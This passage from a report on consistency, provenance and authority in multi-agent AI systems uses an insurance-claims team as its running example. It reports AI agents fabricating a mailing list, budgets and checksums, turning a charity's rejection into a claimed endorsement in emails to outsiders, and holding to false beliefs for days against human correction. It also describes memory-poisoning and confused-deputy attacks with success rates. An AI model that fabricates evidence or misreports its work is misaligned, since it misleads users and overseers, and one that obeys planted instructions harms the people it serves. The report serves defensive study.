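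None of the three is unique to agents. Engineers have handled long business processes and irreversible payments for decades, and Khan cites a 1987 paper on sagas, long transactions in which each step has a matching step that compensates for it. Khan claims that existing theory doesn't describe the combination. For the claims team, the length of generation probably matters most, because it makes collisions regular when they would otherwise be rare.

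### Levels of consistency

A system can prevent any combination of stale generation, phantom tools, causal cascades and reordering. Khan arranges five of the 16 possible combinations as levels.

| Level | Anomalies prevented | Example of a mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | Stale generation | Lock the record, or check before writing that it has not changed |
| L2 | Also causal cascades | Track which work depends on which, and cancel it together |
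| L3 | Also tool-effect reordering | Release actions in the order the agent requested them |
| L4 | Also phantom tools | Check that the planned tool is still there and unchanged |

The four anomalies could be added in 24 different orders, and Khan chose this one for practical reasons. An insurer whose tools change every week might want protection against phantom tools first. Split view falls outside the levels because the levels assume a single store. Khan treats it separately and proves that agents reading from one main copy cannot see different values for the same version of an entry.

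L1 requires more than an accurate copy, which the payment agent had when it read the file at 10:05:00. To prevent stale generation, the system must also keep the entries from changing until the agent writes, or detect that they have changed. No level requires entries to be true, so a false sum passes every check if it is up to date.

Khan supports the levels with 274 machine-checked proof steps written in Verus, a tool for proving properties of programs. The proofs show that the detectors for stale generation, phantom tools and reordering find every case that fits the formal definition, and nothing else. The detector for cascades is broader and can raise false alarms when given only a plain log. The proofs give strong assurance about the modelled system, but they assume that the underlying locks work correctly, and they can't show that a company's real software matches the model.

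### Testing for stale generation

Khan ran three small teams of agents, 100 times each, on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

In the first team, an editor and a reviewer both read the same document before either changed it, and stale generation occurred in 100% of runs. In the second, a planner finished its plan before an executor read it, and the rate was 1%. In the third, a reporter wrote a support ticket, a triager set its priority and an engineer resolved it, and the rate was 35%.

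The design of the first two teams almost guaranteed their results, because editors and reviewers who must both read before writing will always collide, while agents that work strictly in turn almost never will. The three figures therefore show that the detector can distinguish between workflows and that workflow structure has a large effect. Khan states that they do not measure how often stale generation happens in practice.

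The detector counts every case where the old and new values differ, including cases where the difference would not have affected the agent. To measure how often the difference mattered, Khan gave agents the same context twice, once with the old value and once with the new one, and compared their decisions. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases, the engineer's in 18 of 33, and the editor's in none of 100. The editor was writing a definition that did not depend on what it had read. In all these cases the old value was blank, because the agent had read the entry before anyone filled it in. In a separate task where neither value was blank, the decision changed 75% of the time.

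Stale reads are therefore most dangerous when made by agents that judge or act on what others have written. In the claims team, those are the assessment and payment agents.

### Locks, snapshots and their costs

Databases have two standard ways to prevent this kind of error. One is locking, which makes other agents wait until the first has finished with the record. The other is snapshot isolation, in which each agent works from its own copy, and the system rejects an agent's write if the entries it relied on have changed.

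The underpaid claimant's case would go differently under the two methods. Under locking, the payment agent would hold the file from 10:05:00 to 10:05:30 and send $3,500. The assessment agent would then get access, find the claim marked as paid, and have to arrange another $500. Under snapshot isolation, the system would reject the payment agent's work at 10:05:30, and the agent would start again and send $4,000.

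The second outcome depends on the system checking the file before the money moves. If the payment agent sends the transfer before trying to mark the claim as paid, the system can reject the change to the file, but the bank has already sent the money. The insurer could instead let the agent prepare the payment without a lock, then have an ordinary program lock the file for a few milliseconds while it compares the versions and sends the money. The lock would prevent any correction to the file between the check and the transfer.

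In Khan's tests, locking removed stale generation from all three workflows. Snapshot isolation removed it from two but left it in 3% of the support-ticket runs. In those runs, the triager read a ticket and passed its decision on without writing to the store. The system checked only operations that wrote something, so it missed the error. A stricter form of snapshot isolation also checks operations that only read. An insurer using the weaker form would have the same gap if the assessment agent sent the sum to the payment agent in a message and left the file unchanged.

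Khan measured much less overhead from these protections than developers often assume. Developers expect a lot because a rejected write can waste a whole generation. Snapshot isolation added about 8% more tokens on the planner and executor's workflow when each write had a 5% chance of rejection. On the support tickets, locking used about 1.6 times as many tokens as no protection with GPT-4o, and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model. Locking added little or nothing on the other two workflows.

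These averages leave out work that never took effect. Both methods discarded the reviewer's change in every run of the editor-reviewer workflow, which left the document consistent but unreviewed. A team that needs the review has to run the reviewer again, which takes another generation.

The amount of repeated work depends on how often agents collide. In a further test, Khan had up to 16 agents compete for the same entries, with GPT-4o mini redoing any rejected work. The extra tokens rose in proportion to the rejection rate, at about one additional generation per rejection. Under the simple model above, an agent needs e^(λg) attempts on average to finish without the record changing. With one change a minute, that is 1.6 attempts for a 30-second generation but about 20 for a three-minute one. Snapshot isolation is therefore a poor fit for long tasks on busy records. Locking avoids the repeated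 work but makes every other agent wait.

Locks also cause problems when an agent crashes while holding one. Engineers usually give the lock a time limit, after which the system releases it and discards the unfinished change. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) describes a system with a default limit of 30 seconds. On slow cloud machines, where models sometimes took more than 20 seconds to respond, the limit expired before some agents had finished, and the system discarded valid work. A longer limit would give slow agents more time but keep the claim file locked for longer after a crash. Parakhin could offer only rules of thumb for setting the limit, because the response times of language models are hard to predict.

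### Cancelled work and reordered actions

Khan tested protection against causal cascades using a planner, an executor that acted on the plan, and a supervisor that could retract it. Khan ran 200 sessions with each of three models. As supervisor, Claude Haiku 4.5 retracted no plans, GPT-4o mini retracted 15.5%, and Llama 3.2 retracted 44.5%, for a total of 120 retractions.

Khan then replayed the sessions through software with and without protection. The executor's result survived the retraction of the plan in all 120 cases without protection, while the protected software cancelled it in all 120. This follows from the design, since the protected software records that the executor read the plan and cancels the plan and the result together. The test confirms that the mechanism runs as intended with text from real models. The protection can help only while the dependent work is still inside the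 system. If the executor had been a payment agent, cancelling its entry would not have brought back money it had already sent.

Khan tested reordering in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. When a model requests several tool calls in one turn, a standard LangGraph component starts them all at the same time, so a later step can finish before an earlier one. Each model had to set up a database in five steps, from creating it to opening it to live traffic. GPT-4o mini requested several steps together in all 30 runs, and they took effect in the wrong order in 22. In some of those, the software sent live traffic to a database that did not yet exist. Llama 3.2 grouped its requests in three runs, two of which went wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step at a time and had no failures.

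The tools were stand-ins with artificial delays, so 22 out of 30 is not a failure rate for real systems. In every run with grouped requests, the conversation log listed the results in the order the model had requested them, even when the actions had happened in a different order, so a supervisor checking the log would have seen a correct sequence. Running the calls one at a time removed the fault.

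### Old observations in an agent's context

Protecting the shared file does not update the copy already in an agent's context. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) studied this problem separately in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, where they call an observation stale if it is still in the agent's context but no longer matches what the agent would get by reading the same source again. In their opening example, an agent reads that a shop offers free shipping on orders of $100 or more. Somebody lowers the threshold to $50, and the agent later tells a customer that a $60 order does not qualify.

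The experiment used 40 questions that require facts from several documents. The documents were saved as files, with one or more of the necessary facts, such as a date or a name, altered. Once an agent had read the altered text, a program restored the original. The agent could answer correctly only if it stopped relying on what it had first read. With unaltered files, all three models in the study answered all 40 questions correctly, so any errors came from the outdated text.

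The researchers compared four ways of handling the change. The first did nothing, and the second added an alert that a file had been modified. The third gave the agent a tool that displayed the old and new text side by side, and did not let it answer until it had looked at them. The fourth was Concord, their own software, which tracks the source of each observation. When a source changes, Concord corrects the text in the agent's context, or removes it and makes the agent read the file again.

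| Correct answers out of 40 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Comparison tool | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Concord also used 46.4% fewer tokens than the comparison tool.

The weak results for alerts are informative because these are recent models. Liu and colleagues examined the GLM 5.2 runs in detail. When the agent reread a file after an alert, it was right in 17 of 18 cases. When it saw the alert but did not reread the file, it was right in two of eight. In the remaining 14 cases, the alert appeared only as the agent was about to answer. The agent did not reread the file in any of these cases and was right in four. Alerts helped mainly when they led the agent to reread the file. An insurer that relies on notifications would have to require its agents to do so.

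Concord's perfect score comes from a small test built around the fault that Concord repairs. Every task contained an outdated fact, all sources were local files, and the prototype detected only changes made through one editing tool. A script made the changes, so the study did not test several agents working at once.

Concord also does not revise conclusions an agent has already drawn. If the payment agent has already written "pay $3,500" in its plan, correcting the sum elsewhere in its context does not change the plan. Because Concord repairs the context between calls to the model, a change that arrives during the last generation before a payment would come too late. The insurer would still need a check at the moment of payment.

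### Cache coherence

Computer processors had a similar problem long before AI agents did. In a processor with several cores, each core has a small, fast memory called a cache, which holds copies of data from the main memory. When one core changes a value, the copies in the other caches become outdated. Cache-coherence protocols are rules that keep cores from using these outdated copies.

Parakhin adapts MESI, a standard protocol of this kind, for documents that agents share. MESI is named after the four states a copy can be in.

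- Modified: this agent has changed its copy, and the central version is out of date.
- Exclusive: only this agent has a valid copy, and the copy matches the central version.
- Shared: several agents have valid copies.
- Invalid: the copy is out of date, and the agent must fetch a new one before using the document.

Before an agent changes a document, it requests exclusive write access from a central service. The service marks every other copy as invalid. The other agents fetch the new version only when they next need the document.

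The protocol's main purpose is to save money. If a system sends an 8,192-token document to five agents at each of 50 steps, it uses just over two million tokens, mostly on text that has not changed. In simulations with four agents, the protocol cut this kind of token use by 95% when agents rarely changed the documents, and by 84% when half of their actions were changes. The simulations did not run language models, and they compared the protocol with a system that resends everything at every step. Parakhin notes that many production systems already fetch documents only when needed. Those systems would save less.

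Parakhin also promises that no agent will work from an outdated copy for more than a set number of steps, and reports that an automated check with three agents found no violations. But the specification printed in the paper has no rule that makes an agent refresh its copy after that many steps, so it is unclear what would enforce the limit.

The comparison with processors has a weakness that matters for safety. Hardware prevents a core from using a copy marked invalid, but a model can still draw on an outdated paragraph while the text stays in its context. A coherence protocol for agents therefore needs both a service that tracks which copies are valid and something like Concord to remove or correct the old text.

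### Lost updates in released software

The clearest case from real software is a bug in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. Users could see a to-do list while the agents were working, but it vanished when the run ended because a later step had overwritten it with an empty value. LangGraph, which deer-flow runs on, keeps only the latest value of a shared entry unless the developer supplies a rule for merging changes.

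Khan reproduced the bug in a test that used deer-flow's own merging rule. Two items disappeared without an error message when the rule was off, and both survived when it was on. The test involved no language model, so the loss did not depend on an agent reasoning badly.

Adding the merging rule caused a new error because another component defined the same list in an incompatible way, and removing the rule brought back the old bug. Both problems were still open when Khan wrote. The developers had to get every component to follow the same rule for the list, which is a coordination problem among the developers themselves.

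Khan describes the merging rule as a step from L0 to L1 but does not claim that the bug was a case of stale generation. L1 formally excludes only stale generation, which requires an agent to have read the entry that somebody else changed. A system could therefore meet the definition of L1 and still let a step overwrite a to-do list it had never read. An insurer that wants to protect its claim files should ask a supplier about lost updates as well as the level.

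A second case involves Letta, a system that gives agents long-term memory and lets several of them share a block of text. In six trials, Khan asked four agents to add their next step to a shared plan at the same time. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared. Letta's documentation warns about this and advises giving each agent its own section.

A lost to-do item is only a nuisance, but the allergy note disappears from the medical claim in the same way.

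### Old problems and constructed examples

One objection to this research is that it describes nothing new. Khan agrees, writing that "the phenomena are classical," and claims no new theory of how simultaneous operations interfere. The contribution is the proofs, detectors and working software. Commercial workflow systems already manage long processes with irreversible steps, and Khan claims no improvement on their methods for handling cancelled or reordered work.

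This weakens any argument that agents need a new kind of infrastructure for consistency. But these methods protect a system only if somebody has turned them on, and popular agent tools can leave them off, as LangGraph's default setting and Letta's shared blocks do.

The other objection is about evidence. Khan's main example is a flight-booking agent that reads a travel date of 14 June and books that date after the user has changed it to 21 June. Khan invented this scenario rather than taking it from the records of a working system. Khan also looked for stale generation in the public collection of MAST traces. Software could convert 600 of the 1,242 traces into a usable form, and none of the 600 contained a case. In most of those systems, agents did not read and write the same entries, so stale generation had little opportunity to occur.

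Results differ when agents share entries that can change. Khan built six teams modelled on the published examples for two popular frameworks. Five shared no changeable entries and had no stale generation in 500 runs. The sixth shared a workspace, and stale generation occurred in 90 of its 100 runs. That rate applies to one design, on one older model, with agents taking turns in a fixed order.

Khan also searched for a released framework that keeps using an old copy throughout a generation and found none. LangGraph and Letta both give the agent the current state each time it generates. The study by Liu and colleagues suggests also checking the agent's conversation history. Frameworks refresh the state they manage, but a file the agent has read through a tool can stay in that history unchanged. The study's shipping example used OpenHands, a released toolkit for coding agents, although the researchers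 staged the change to the file.

The evidence for lost updates therefore comes from released software, while the evidence for stale generation between agents comes from experiments. Nobody has measured how often either occurs in production or how often it harms anyone. A company can easily measure the frequency in its own system. If the claims system records which version of the file an agent read and which version was current when the agent acted, comparing the two will show every action that relied on an old version.

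## Provenance: how a false entry becomes a shared fact

Locks and version checks can keep a claim file up to date, but they cannot ensure that its entries are true. An agent can recover from a stale entry, which was once correct, by reading the source again, but rereading the file doesn't help when the entry was false from the start. If the intake agent writes that a plumber's report is on file when the claimant sent none, every agent that rereads the file will find the same statement, and every version number will match.

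To find the error, somebody has to know where the entry came from. Provenance is the record of who wrote an entry, when, and from what evidence. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, defines it as an entry's source, its timestamp and the transformation that produced it. The transformation matters because memory systems often summarise or rewrite what they store. The survey finds that research has concentrated more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or correcting it.

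Memory systems can also introduce falsehoods on their own. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for these systems, reports that they frequently invent, distort and omit facts while storing and retrieving information.

### Four ways a falsehood spreads

- Cascade: an agent passes on an error, and the next agent accepts it as valid input. The intake agent reads a handwritten $4,000 as $9,000, the assessment agent subtracts the claimant's $500 share, and the payment agent sends $8,500.
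- False consensus: several agents agree on the same wrong answer. Three assessment agents all conclude that a policy covers slow leaks when it does not, and the insurer takes their agreement as confirmation.
- Drift: shared meanings move away from the facts in small steps. "Verified" in the claim file first means that an agent phoned the plumber, then that the invoice has a phone number on it, and finally that there is an invoice.
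- Memory poisoning: somebody deliberately gets a false statement or an instruction into the agents' memory.

These overlap, since a cascade can start a drift and an attacker can start either.

Early errors do the most damage in a cascade. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak in which one agent made a plan, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. Drift is harder to investigate because it may have no first error or moment of decision. In the "verified" example, each agent used the word much as earlier agents had.

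### The AI Village contact list

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, lets agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals. In spring 2025, four agents worked there for two hours a day. Each had its own computer, internet access and lasting memory, and they shared a group chat that visitors could join. They had decided to write a story called *Resonance* and celebrate it in person with 100 people. By the time of the episode, the four were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

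AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the organisers' own account, reports that o3 invented a budget and a phone during the search for a venue. o3 then invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create an empty file, which it named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the list, although several humans told them repeatedly that the file had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents themselves and the project's help desk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venues, and o3 eventually included some local media outlets. According to an automated summary in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, which is marked as possibly inaccurate, o3 also reported checksums (codes calculated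 from a file's contents) for files that did not exist. The agents finally accepted that there had never been a list. Twenty-three people came to the event on 18 June.

Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, puts the loss at more than eight hours of every agent's time. The list was therefore a failure of both performance and integrity, and it hurt nobody outside the project. The organisers had not lost control, because they could still have switched the agents off. But telling the agents the truth, the mildest form of control, failed for four days. An insurer's manager who tells the agents on the claims team that there is no plumber's report will expect them to stop relying on it.

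### What made the invention last

Reid and colleagues emphasise the empty file, which agents that came across it treated as proof that the list was real. AI Digest points to memory, observing that the other agents tended to take o3's statements at face value and write these new "facts" into their notes. An organiser gave the agents the same explanation for a similar false belief, that their signup form had received responses which were then lost. He told them he thought one agent had hallucinated this and "you all recorded it to your memory". Tekofsky blames "sycophantic agreement", the agents' habit of going along with one another.

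These explanations concern different stages. The message from o3 created the claim, and agreement spread it. The file made the claim more believable by giving it a name and a location, although an agent that opened the file would have found nothing inside. The claim probably lasted because the agents wrote it into their memories. According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a Village agent's notes are part of every prompt it receives. Each session would then have started with the false claim, and a human's correction in the chat could last only if the agents added it to their notes too.

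This is an inference, because nobody has rerun the episode without the file or without the notes. Storage alone does not fully explain why some information sticks and some does not, and AI Digest is still exploring the question. For example, Gemini emailed the other agents an illustration for their story, and they ignored it.

A single agent can lose track of a source in the same way. When o3 lacked real data, it often made up plausible placeholders and later treated them as real. AI Village suspects that when o3 compressed its memory, it kept the placeholders but dropped the fact that they were made up.

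Tekofsky describes the Village as an existence proof, not a controlled experiment. The Village ran one instance of each model, so an oddity of one agent's memory could be mistaken for a trait of the model. AI Digest eventually removed o3 after months of hallucinations, and GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, had not shown the same failures by the end of 2025. However, the Village still had false shared beliefs after newer models joined. According to AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)*, the agents took until about day 324 to correct a "year-long misconception" about who could turn on GitHub Pages, a service for publishing websites.

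### How a rejection became an endorsement

A later Village episode shows meanings drifting. The agents had built an online tool that helps people find out which benefits they can claim, and they emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International replied, sending separate rejections to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and called this "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection correctly, but eventually described the tool as one Heifer had validated and was "deploying globally".

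AI Village found no stated intent to deceive in the agents' reasoning. As Opus 4.1 wrote, its notes contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. It already had the truth, so better access to the record would not have helped.

In two weeks, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails about this tool and a puzzle game, most of which contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone, but unlike the contact list, those went to outside parties. The harm was slight, but an agent that tells a claimant "the insurer has validated your claim" on similar grounds could lead them to hire a builder they cannot afford.

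### When a majority is wrong

A natural defence is to ask several agents the same question and take the majority answer. If three agents each make a mistake 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

The vote removes almost three quarters of the errors. But suppose all three agents read the same claim file, and a false entry misleads them all in 5% of cases. Independent mistakes bring each agent's total error rate to 10%. The majority is now wrong about 5.8% of the time, about twice as often as before. Adding more agents would reduce only the independent errors, so even 100 agents could not bring the rate below 5%. If false entries caused all of the errors, a vote would be wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent.

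Agents can also share mistakes because their models have learned similar things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined three datasets. For the two drawn from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, it measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This rate matters for voting because a few correct agents can still win if the wrong answers are scattered.

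| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

In the third set, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated. The 60% figure applies only to the 71 models on Helm, but Reid and colleagues quote it as if it described all 350-plus models.

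Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. An insurer that buys the three best models from three companies may therefore get models whose mistakes overlap more than it expects.

The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how similar the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who had never met would also tend to choose the same ones. The vote still fails, whatever the reason for the shared mistake.

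*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to identify which one. Comparing the vote with the best model is a hard test, since an insurer may not know in advance which model is best, but the insurer would gain more from finding out than from adding voters.

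Shared mistakes also weaken a checker, an agent that reviews another agent's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake. It overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

### Agents that follow the group

The calculations above assume that agents answer separately. When agents read each other's answers first, they may change their own to match the group's. Reid and colleagues connect this with training that rewards models for being agreeable to users. Each agent that switches to the majority's answer makes the majority larger, which puts more pressure on the next agent.

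Weng and colleagues found substantial conformity across a range of leading models. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent's confidence in its first answer was strongly related to whether it later conformed. Neither result explains why the Village agents held out against human correction for four days. Reid and colleagues note that conformity tests measure how readily an agent switches to a wrong answer, but not how firmly it keeps that answer afterwards.

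An insurer can reduce conformity cheaply by hiding the agents' answers from one another until all have answered, changing the order in which they contribute, shortening the history they see, or adding an agent that argues against the majority. Hiding answers removes the group's influence but does nothing about a false entry that every agent has read or a mistake that every model has learned.

### Poisoned memory

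An attacker can poison an agent's memory without access to it if the agent reads something the attacker wrote, such as an email or a document, and stores part of it. The claims team reads documents from strangers all day, so it is exposed to this kind of attack.

A planted memory lets an attacker cause harm repeatedly and after a delay. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email falsely stating that a user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the instruction as a preference might forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context. In the claims team, a planted note that a repair firm's invoices are reliable could lead the team to overpay for months, and one that links a certain address to fraud could lead it to deny honest claimants their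 money.

Yang and colleagues measured how long such an entry keeps its effect. They ran an agent through sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, where only a memory system carried information from one task to the next. In each run, one tool result contained the poisoned text. They tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and counted the runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task.

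| Memory system | Basic attack | Attack tuned to the memory system | Long harmless history already in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 45% |

The runs in the last column mixed all four kinds of task, so their difference from the other columns is not due to the history alone. But the poisoned text also reached later tasks less often than in mixed runs with no history, because it had to compete with more harmless entries. Letta's results changed most. It looked fairly safe against the basic attack, weak against the tuned one, and fully resistant in the last test, so no one could have predicted the third result from the second.

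The systems stored the text much more often than the agents acted on it. In the basic attack, four of the systems kept some form of the text in at least about 98% of runs, and Mem0, which extracts facts and discards the rest, kept it in 61%. Even when a system retrieved the text for a later task, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in less than a quarter of cases. Tuning raised this share to between 29% and 64%. In all five systems, some agents also wrote new entries that repeated the poisoned content. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make an instruction look like an established rule.

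Other recent measurements are also high, though they count different things.

- *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) gave agents the memories of a normal working week before attacking them. They stored the false memories in 98% of attempts on average, and the memories affected later behaviour in about 60%.
- *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that the subject of the later request matters. For one set of attacks, success from start to finish was 41% to 74% when the request was related to the false memory and at most 1% when it was not. Two commercial assistants, ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each stored 24 of 25 false memories, but the researchers had picked these from attacks that already worked.
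- *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents, and poisoned memory shifted their answers towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Without poisoning, the same agents were right at least 91% of the time, so good performance on ordinary tasks was no sign of resistance.

*MemPoison* is the most relevant of these to shared memory because it compared entries by source. Entries from other agents and from tools did more harm than entries from users. This fits the Village, where the agents believed o3 over the people in the chat.

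Poisoned content can also spread between agents with separate memories. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), simulated office workers and private individuals each had their own assistant, and the assistants could affect each other only through documents their users exchanged. In the larger simulations, content from one document reached 60% to 80% of the assistants, passing through up to eight in a row. The researchers wrote the attack and designed the simulated workplaces, so the result shows that such spread is possible but is weak evidence of how likely it is in a real company. The other success rates cited here have the same limitation because they also come from staged attacks.

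An agent may itself poison the memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals in their instructions. The agents could store these goals for a later agent to pursue, even one that used a different model. When the researchers turned off the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

An insurer could avoid much of this by storing and retrieving less. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that writing to memory freely and retrieving from it often helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. It adds that existing defences against malicious instructions only partly cover memory.

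### Labels, verified entries and outside checks

A provenance label attaches an entry's origin to the entry. For the burst-pipe claim, the file might look like this.

| Entry | Writer | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount claimed: $4,000 | Intake agent | Claimant's form | Claimed |
| Cause: burst pipe | Assessment agent | Photographs | Inferred |
| Plumber's report: on file | Intake agent | None | Generated |
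| Policy: active | Database program | Policy database | Verified |

A manager would notice the third row, and a program could refuse to release money based on it. Reid and colleagues think such a label would have helped in the Village by distinguishing the empty file Sonnet created from a list it had found.

Another recommendation is to keep verified entries separate from generated ones and tell agents to give the verified ones more weight. An entry counts as verified here only if somebody has compared it with a source the agents do not control, so it isn't enough for a second agent to read the file and agree.

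Labels also let an agent count a claim's original sources rather than the entries that repeat it. By the second day of the search, a Village agent could have found the contact list in its own notes, in a colleague's messages and in the name of a file. Labels would have shown that all three came from one message from o3, so the agent could have counted them as one piece of evidence rather than three.

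Checking an entry against outside sources tests whether it is true, which labels cannot do. The insurer can phone the plumber, ask the bank who owns an account, or compare the date of the loss with weather records. Periodic checks limit drift, as does defining words like "verified" precisely in every agent's instructions. Outside checks also restore the value of a second opinion, which is lost when three agents read the same file and share its errors. An agent that examines the photographs and another that phones the plumber are likely to make different mistakes.

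Outside checks take time, and some facts, such as how long a pipe has leaked, have no convenient outside source. The insurer therefore has to choose which entries to check. The obvious ones are those that lead to irreversible actions, such as the account number before a transfer or the allergy list before a prescription.

### What a label does not show

An entry can be false even when its label correctly shows who wrote it. If a claimant sends a forged invoice, the file will correctly list the claimant as the source. The assessment agent can use that label to judge how far to trust the invoice only if the insurer already knows how far to trust claimants.

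Agents can get a label wrong, just like any other entry. If the intake agent can invent a plumber's report, it can also write "source: plumber's email" beside it. The checksums that o3 reportedly produced for missing files were similar false evidence. Software outside the model therefore has to write the labels, using its own log of what each agent opened and when. That log can show that the agent opened an email before writing the entry, but not that the email supports the entry.

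Summarising can separate a claim from the label that identifies its source. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for cases where summarising transforms stored content that an agent later reuses. Suppose a memory service condenses 40 notes about repair firms into one paragraph. A claim that a firm made about itself can end up beside facts that the insurer checked, stated just as confidently. To prevent this, the system would have to carry every source's label into the summary, but a paragraph with 40 sources gives an agent little help in deciding which sentence to doubt.

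Agents may also ignore labels. Opus 4.1 had the rejection from Heifer in its notes, along with the source, and still wrote the opposite. When a false entry could hurt somebody, a program that blocks the action is safer than an instruction to read labels carefully.

Using models from different companies can make mistakes less alike when each agent has good evidence and reasons on its own, but it, too, gives little protection when one agent made up the evidence the others receive. The four agents that searched for the contact list came from three companies, and the false belief spread to all of them.

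Labels may be most useful after someone discovers a falsehood. If the insurer learns that a repair firm planted a note in March, it needs to find every assessment and later note that relied on the planted one. With provenance labels, staff could follow links from the planted note to these entries, correct them and contact the affected claimants without rereading months of claims. Ding and colleagues describe this ability to roll back as the rarest in the systems they surveyed.

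## Authority: who may read, write and delegate

A provenance label shows who wrote an entry, but not whether that agent was entitled to write it or what other agents may do because of it. Both depend on authority, which is what a principal has allowed an agent to do. Shared memory tends to merge the authority to read, the authority to write and the authority to delegate.

- May this agent read the entry?
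- May this agent change it?
- Does a request from another agent carry any authority?

If every agent in the claims team can open and save the whole claim file, the insurer has authorized them all to read and write every entry, perhaps without considering whether it should. It could instead set permissions for each field.

| Entry | Intake agent | Assessment agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
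| Claimant's documents | Read and write | Read | None |
| Account number | Read and write | None | Read |
| Sum owed | None | Read and write | Read |
| Payment status | Read | Read | Read and write |
| Notes | Read and write | Read and write | Read |

These permissions would have prevented the lost update of the claimant's account number. They would also keep medical documents away from the payment agent, which does not need them.

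They do not answer the third question. Suppose the intake agent writes "Agreed at $9,000, please pay today" in the notes, and the payment agent reads it. Both agents have stayed within their permissions, but the table has no rule for whether the payment agent should obey the note.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is an agent that holds a permission and uses it on behalf of another agent that lacks it. Reid and colleagues point out that the pattern is not specific to AI. It could happen in the claims team as follows.

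1. A claimant's letter includes the sentence "Your assessor has agreed to $9,000, so please arrange payment today."
2. The intake agent cannot use the insurer's bank account, so it asks the payment agent to pay the agreed $9,000.
3. The payment agent treats the message as an approved instruction and requests the transfer.
4. The bank confirms that the payment agent may make transfers and sends the money.

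Every permission check worked correctly. The intake agent never accessed the bank account, and the bank received a request from an agent entitled to make it. But the assessment agent, which was supposed to decide whether the insurer owed anything, took no part. The insurer had separated assessment from payment to prevent unassessed claims from being paid, but one message bypassed that safeguard. The intake agent could cause this without malice, by repeating a claimant's statement as fact.

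Reid and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent without the permission launches a new agent that has it and tells the new agent what to do. This can happen only if the system lets agents create other agents.

### Why language models are prone to it

Reid and colleagues attribute the problem partly to training. Developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them, and models trust the output of other agents in the same way.

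*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason. A model receives both instructions and data as tokens in its context window, and has no reliable way to tell them apart. The insurer's rules, a colleague's message and a claimant's letter are all text. The paper also argues that current agents lack a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom they serve, who else is affected, and what they owe to each. The researchers found that agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, recently or coercively.

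Shapira and colleagues conclude that the weakness is a structural feature of these systems and that developers cannot simply fix it like a bug. However, agents do not obey everything they read. In one of their tests, an agent refused every time a researcher tried to make it spread malicious instructions to others by hiding them in encoded text, in an image and behind fake administrator commands.

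Unlike those attempts, which looked like attacks, a request to pay an agreed claim looks like ordinary work. To judge the request correctly, the payment agent needs information that is not in the message.

### Narrowing and rechecking authority

One defence is to narrow authority at each delegation, so that an agent can pass on only part of what it may do itself. If A₀ is the set of actions the principal allows, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the sets allowed to successive agents in a chain, the rule is

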